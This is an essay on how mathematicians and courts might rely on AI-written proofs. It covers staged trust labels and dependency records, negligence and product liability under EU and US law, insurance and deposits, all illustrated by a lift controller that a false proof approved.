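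OpenAI's October theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 shows how quickly people can digest a readable proof. Experts had unpacked the argument within two weeks of its release, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, says it combines many ideas that people had already toyed with. Alpöge's theorem that all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2 implies OpenAI's, but for now mathematicians who want to learn a method will get more from OpenAI's weaker result.

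### Relying on a proof in stages

Number theorists already have a way to use a result before they are sure of it. Maier notes that thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis and say so in their statements. If the hypothesis turned out to be false, mathematicians would know which theorems to reconsider. The same practice can work for AI-written proofs if people label each result with the checks it has passed, record what depends on it, limit its use according to how much harm an error could do, and withdraw the dependent results if its proof is found to be wrong.

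A useful label for a proof lists facts separately, such as whether software has verified the theorem and whether people understand the argument, because a single grade would hide the difference.

| Result | Formal check | Human reading | Support from other work | What a user can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Several kernels, statement compared with Mathlib's | Nobody can yet explain the whole proof | None yet | The theorem |
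| No zeros above 7/8 | Lean, repeated by an outsider | Experts have unpacked the argument | Follows from the Riemann hypothesis | The theorem and its method |
| Closest grid point is hard to approximate | Lean | Two favorable reports, some calculations abbreviated | A stronger theorem | The theorem, if the definitions match |
| Ehrhart's volume limit | Lean | Two reports, one asking for major revision | Only a related result | The theorem, if the Lean statement matches, but not every step in the paper |

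Authors can supply part of the label themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, requires a named person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of it they understand.

Recording dependencies is easy in Lean, where software can trace every theorem that a proof uses. In prose, an author who cites a 200-page paper should name the lemma and version so that readers can tell whether a correction matters. A cautious author can also write "if theorem A holds, then B". If the proof of A fails, the implication still holds, and someone may later prove A another way. Authors also have to check that a proof covers the exact assumption they need. A theorem that assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis for functions outside the Dirichlet family is still conditional after Alpöge's proof.

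The record also shows how much depends on one result. Suppose 20 otherwise sound papers use a theorem that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. On average, two of the 20 arguments will fail, but either none will or all 20 will. Checking the shared theorem once is worth more than giving each of the 20 papers another referee.

How far to rely on a theorem depends on what an error would cost. If d is the chance that the theorem is wrong, B is the gain from using it when it is right and C is the loss when it is wrong, using it is worthwhile on average when

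(1 − d)B > dC.

With 9.8 percent doubt about a theorem, relying on it is worthwhile if the loss should it be false is no more than about nine times the gain should it be true. With 0.8 percent doubt, the loss can be more than 100 times the gain. A mathematician choosing a research topic may lose only a few weeks if the theorem is false, so can reasonably start at once. A company that has to replace its encryption because of a false theorem could lose far more than it gained.

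Waiting is worthwhile only while the chance that someone will find an error is high enough to justify the delay. Suppose relying on a wrong theorem does 100 times as much harm as a month's delay, and there is a 10 percent chance that the proof is wrong. If readers have a 20 percent monthly chance of finding an existing error, the chance that they find one next month is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent. Counting the harm from a month's delay as 1 unit, waiting that month prevents 2 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile. After about four months with no error found, the doubt has fallen to around 4 percent, and waiting another month would do more harm than it prevents. If the monthly chance of finding an existing error is only 0.2 percent, a month's wait prevents just 0.02 units of harm, so waiting isn't worthwhile even at the start. The proof is no safer in that case, and the user has to choose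 between paying someone to check it, finding a way to do without it, and accepting a 10 percent risk.

When someone reports an error, the person keeping the record should first mark the dependent results as suspended. For example, withdrawing everything that used Chapter 6 of OpenAI's manuscript because of a missing bar would have been a mistake. The record keeper should link to the exact passage and say whether the objection is a confirmed error, an unfilled gap, or a step that the author merely left out. If other experts confirm an error, the theorem and the results that need it should be withdrawn, with the old versions and the reason kept public.

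Some of those results may be recoverable. After finding his mistake, Voevodsky proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications of the original. Authors who had recorded exactly what they took from his paper could have checked this in an afternoon, but those who had cited it only in general terms would have had to reread their own proofs.

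## Assigning legal liability for a false proof

Withdrawing a false theorem is enough when only other papers rely on it. If engineers used it to build a machine that hurts someone, the injured person still has medical bills after the theorem is withdrawn. Courts can make a person or company pay for the harm, and people who expect to pay for mistakes have a reason to check more carefully.

### What professionals owe when they sign

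An auditor who signs an opinion on a company's accounts owes that company the care of a reasonably competent auditor. Courts have been more reluctant to let outsiders sue. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender had relied on it. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because accountants might otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In Caparo v Dickman (1990), Britain's House of Lords similarly held that auditors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, not to an investor deciding whether to buy shares. Legislatures have made exceptions. People who buy newly issued American securities can sue the accountants who certified the figures in the registration statement, and the accountants then have to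 prove that they took reasonable care.

Engineers who put their seal on a design usually owe a duty to their client and to anyone the design could physically injure. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A change to the supporting rods had doubled the load on some connections, and nobody had redone the calculation. Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible.

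Firms that certify safety-critical software check the code, tests and development records against an industry standard. The manufacturer hires them, and their duty to everyone else varies by country. In the best-known European case about certifiers, TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that national law determines when a certifier must compensate patients.

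A claimant who alleges negligence has to prove that the professional owed them a duty, fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and caused the loss by doing so. A wrong result alone doesn't prove negligence. If the referees of the Kepler conjecture proof had certified a flawed proof after four years of reading, it would have been hard to call them careless. Fault is much easier to show if the professional skipped a check that others in the field always make.

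A wrong theorem in a journal rarely makes anyone liable, because its readers have no contract with the author and usually lose only time. Someone who spent a day studying one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October almost certainly has no legal claim.

### A lift that moves with its door open

Suppose a company gives an AI system the design of its new lift controller and gets back a proof that the controller never moves the car while a door is open. The proof doesn't cover what happens when power returns after a cut and the controller briefly relies on an old door-sensor reading. A certifier approves the controller based on the proof, and the owner of an apartment building installs the lift. After a power cut, the car moves with a door open and breaks a passenger's leg.

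| Possible defendant | Likely claim | Main difficulty for the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Lift maker (manufacturer) | Product liability | Few, if the lift plainly malfunctioned |
| AI developer | Product liability or negligence | Showing that a proof counts as a product, or that the developer owed passengers a duty |
| Certifier | Negligence | Showing a duty to passengers and a careless check |
| Building owner (deployer) | Negligence | Showing that the owner ran or maintained the lift badly |

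The passenger's case against the lift maker hardly depends on the proof, because the lift was unsafe whatever the maker believed about it. The proof matters more when the maker tries to recover its money from the AI developer or the certifier. The maker's contracts with them will largely decide that dispute. Suppliers of general-purpose chatbots usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy, so a maker that didn't negotiate a warranty may bear the whole loss.

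Nobody can sue the AI system, because it has no legal personality. It also has no assets, and no licence for a professional board to take away. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of "electronic person" status for advanced robots. Even with that status, somebody would have to give the system money to pay claims, and a developer who could choose the amount would be tempted to keep it small.

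Under the California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A lift maker there could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the mistake, or that someone else was more at fault.

### When the defendant can't pay

Liability deters carelessness only up to the amount a defendant can lose. Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a firm with €5 million in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing a €50 million loss, the expected harm is €500,000, but the firm's own expected loss is only €50,000 because it can lose no more than its assets. The people it injures bear the other €450,000.

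The gap changes how much checking the firm will pay for. Suppose an independent review of the proof costs €200,000 and would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The review would prevent €450,000 of expected harm but save the firm only €45,000, which is 0.9 percent of its €5 million in assets. A firm that looks only at its own costs will therefore skip the review. The firm would need about €22 million in assets before the review paid for itself.

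AI provers may make this problem more common. A firm that once needed a team of specialists to argue that a controller was safe might now need only three employees and a subscription to an AI prover. A lift maker that small may be unable to compensate an injured passenger, who then needs a claim against somebody richer, most obviously the AI developer. The passenger could also recover only as much from a sponsor who signed for the proof as that sponsor can pay.

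### What European product law reaches

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and explicitly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Each member state must write the rules into its own law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline. Lifts already in service stay under the older rules, but a software update that substantially modifies an old lift can bring it under the new ones.

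A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. An injured passenger has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. A car that moves with its door open probably qualifies. In less obvious cases, the court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the passenger shows that a defect is likely. The passenger doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

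The court can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. The evidence might include the proof, earlier drafts that failed a check, and any tests of the restart after a power cut. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the lift was defective. The maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the passenger.

The maker's best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A convincing false proof doesn't establish that the defect was undiscoverable. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of the EU law, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer knew. The defence fails if an engineer could have found the fault by switching the power off and on.

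The AI developer's position is much less certain. The directive treats an AI system as a product and its provider as a manufacturer, but it doesn't treat information as a product. Its recitals count the content of digital files and "mere source code" as information. A written proof seems to be information, and a file of Lean code may be too. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line under the older rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

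The passenger could reply that the AI system is the defective product and the false proof is only the way it caused harm. No court has yet ruled on this argument under the new directive. The developer would be easier to hold liable if the prover were part of the lift, for example by running inside the controller and approving each software update before installation. The prover would then be a component, and the directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the whole product.

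The passenger probably can't use the directive to claim against Lean's developers or the certifier. Lean is free and open-source, and the directive doesn't apply to such software when its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Even if a kernel bug had let the false proof through, the passenger would therefore still have to claim against the lift maker. The certifier isn't on the directive's list of liable businesses either, unless it presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the lift. National law still governs claims against certifiers.

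The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It excludes companies' losses, property used only for work, and purely financial loss. A bank could lose €50 million because of a false proof that an encryption method is secure and have no claim under the directive. It would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law.

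The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal, would have made some negligence claims easier. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* lists new rights to information and rebuttable presumptions about fault and causation as its main additions, which might have helped the passenger sue the certifier or the building owner. The European Commission abandoned the proposal, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025.

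### American audit laws

Three recent American laws provide for outside audits of AI, but none requires anyone to check a proof. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that it is the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models.

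The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor examines whether the developer follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, AI-driven cyberattacks or crimes, or a model evading control. The definition excludes a broken leg in a lift, and it also excludes a much larger accident caused by a false proof unless the accident happens in one of those ways.

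Only the state's Attorney General can seek the bill's main civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first violation would cost even the smallest company with the audit duty at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The bill gives injured people no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights unchanged.

California's SB 813 creates a state designation for organisations that assess AI risks. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that would have protected defendants from civil claims over harm from AI systems that a designated private body had certified. Lawmakers dropped that immunity. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and in a lawsuit over harm from AI an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". If the AI developer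 in the lift case had paid for an audit, it could show it to the court as evidence of care, and the passenger could argue that nobody had tested the system's proofs.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They must sign their reports, describe what they couldn't assess and keep the supporting documents for ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer the case for enforcement.

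| Law | Status | Effect on the lift passenger's claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 | Makes the lift maker liable without fault, and may reach the AI developer |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in October 2025 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None directly, since it governs developers' handling of catastrophic risk |
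| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026, with criteria for auditors due by 2028 | Makes a voluntary audit relevant evidence |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026, with registration from 2029 | None directly, since it governs auditors of legal compliance |
| California AB 316 | Enacted in October 2025 | Stops defendants from blaming the AI system's autonomy |

### Strict liability and a duty for certifiers

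Legislators could go beyond these laws and make deployers liable without fault whenever they rely on a false proof. This makes sense if the deployer decided that the proof was good enough. If a hospital designs its own controller, has an AI system prove it safe and installs it, the hospital is in the best position to ask for another check. The EU directive already treats a business that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer. The case is weaker for the owner of an apartment building, who bought a certified lift and can't tell a good proof from a bad one. Strict liability would still compensate the passenger, but it would do little to improve the checking unless the owner could pass the cost back to the maker.

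A certifier's duty for an AI-written proof would be easier to define than it looks. Nobody can expect a certifier to read a million lines of Lean, but a competent one can compare the formal statement with the safety requirement, confirm that the mathematical model includes events such as a power cut, run current versions of several kernels, and test the physical device. A certifier would be at fault for skipping the comparison and missing a mismatch, such as a model of the lift that never loses power, but not for making the comparison carefully and relying on a kernel with an unknown bug.

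California's rules for AI auditors are a useful model for the certifier's report, particularly the requirement to state what the auditor didn't examine. Illinois's bill adds that the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. Neither rule stops the lift maker from choosing a lenient certifier. If certifiers owed a duty to everyone who relied on a proof they approved, they would face the unlimited claims that worried the court in Ultramares. Legislators could limit the duty to people the product physically injures, and cap liability at an amount the certifier must insure.

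### Compulsory insurance

Insurance deals with the judgment-proof problem because the insurer has the money the firm lacks. Suppose the lift maker with €5 million in assets has to insure against the full €50 million loss. If the insurer charges only the expected cost, the premium is €500,000 without the independent review and €50,000 with it. Paying €200,000 for the review reduces the maker's total cost from €500,000 to €250,000, so the maker has a good reason to buy it.

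Liability insurance encourages makers of AI provers to have proofs reviewed only if the insurer can tell whether they did and how much the review helps. If every maker pays the same premium, a careful one saves nothing. The insurer would need a measurement of how often the checker accepts false proofs, preferably from a test against a prover trained to fool it. Insurers have very few past claims over AI-written proofs, so early premiums would partly be guesses.

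A worse problem arises when many makers use copies of the same AI prover. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 makers, each with a 1 percent chance of a €50 million accident. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten, costing €500 million, and has less than a 1 percent chance of seeing more than 20, so a reserve of €1 billion would nearly always be enough. But if all 1,000 makers used the same prover and its proofs share one mistake, there might be a 99 percent chance of no accidents and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. The expected cost is the same, but 1,000 accidents would cost €50 billion and bankrupt the insurer.

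An insurer could limit how many of its policies depend on the same prover, or charge manufacturers less when their checks don't share the prover's weaknesses. For the largest losses, governments could copy the arrangement for American nuclear plants, whose operators buy private insurance and must also contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The EU directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent. It also doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance.

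### Deposits that a false proof forfeits

A deposit can penalise a false proof before anyone gets hurt. The lift maker, or the AI developer, deposits money with an independent body and loses it if someone shows that the proof is wrong. The deterrence condition for human authors requires the deposit to be larger than the gain from a false proof divided by the chance of exposure. If early approval of the controller is worth €1 million and readers have a 20 percent chance of exposing a false proof, the deposit must be more than €5 million.

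A deposit of that size would take everything the small lift maker owns. A richer firm that could have earned 6 percent on the money would lose about €300,000 a year, whether or not its proof was correct. Giving part of the deposit to whoever finds the mistake would help. If the reward attracted enough readers to raise the chance of exposure to 50 percent, a deposit of just over €2 million would be enough. A bonding company could also guarantee the deposit for a fee, but it would probably want someone to check the proof first.

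The rules must define precisely what counts as a mistake. For a formal proof, the body holding the money could fix the statement in advance and pay out if an updated kernel rejects the proof, or if someone produces a valid sequence of events in which the car moves with its door open. Prose proofs would lead to more disputes over whether a missing step is a mistake, so the body would have to hear the maker's side before releasing money.

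Deposits suit proofs that support a valuable product. In ordinary mathematics, they would shut out hobbyists, as would a large fee for each new name.

### Harm that no payment can repair

Liability can prevent harm because a firm that expects to pay damages, or whose insurer demands a review, takes precautions before anything happens. In the lift example, the review costs money years before any trial. Critics can object that liability still arrives too late, and they are partly right. A false proof about a payment system could let thieves empty it in minutes, while a lawsuit takes years. Under the EU directive, the right to compensation generally expires after ten years, and a hidden flaw could last longer.

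The objection to relying on liability is strong when the possible harm is larger than any defendant or insurer could cover. Suppose a company with €1 billion in assets takes a 0.01 percent risk of a €50 billion disaster. The expected harm is €5 million, but the company's expected loss is only €100,000. Compensation also can't bring back people who have died. For such uses, a regulator should require approval before anyone relies on the proof, along with protections that would still work if the theorem were false. For example, a lift can have a mechanical interlock that holds the car in place whenever a door is open, whatever the controller does.

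### Keeping firms willing to report errors

Liability may also discourage firms from admitting mistakes. Suppose the lift maker discovers the flaw after selling 200 lifts. A recall would cost €1 million, while keeping quiet leaves a 10 percent chance of a €50 million accident. The recall would prevent up to €5 million of expected harm, but the maker has only €5 million in assets to lose, so keeping quiet would cost it €500,000 on average, less than the recall. An insurer liable for the full loss would rather pay for the recall.

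The EU directive avoids some of this conflict. A recall can count as evidence, but according to the recitals it should not by itself create a presumption that the product was defective. Releasing an improved version doesn't by itself make the old one defective either. But a maker that fails to supply a necessary safety update can remain liable for the resulting harm. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair after an accident as proof of negligence or a defect.

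Legislators could extend the same approach to proofs. A developer that promptly reports a false lemma to everyone who used it could keep part of its deposit and avoid a fine, while one that knew and said nothing would lose the whole deposit and pay a fine. Injured people should be able to sue in either case. US aviation already has a similar compromise. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA programme can often avoid a penalty from the regulator, but passengers can still sue over an accident.
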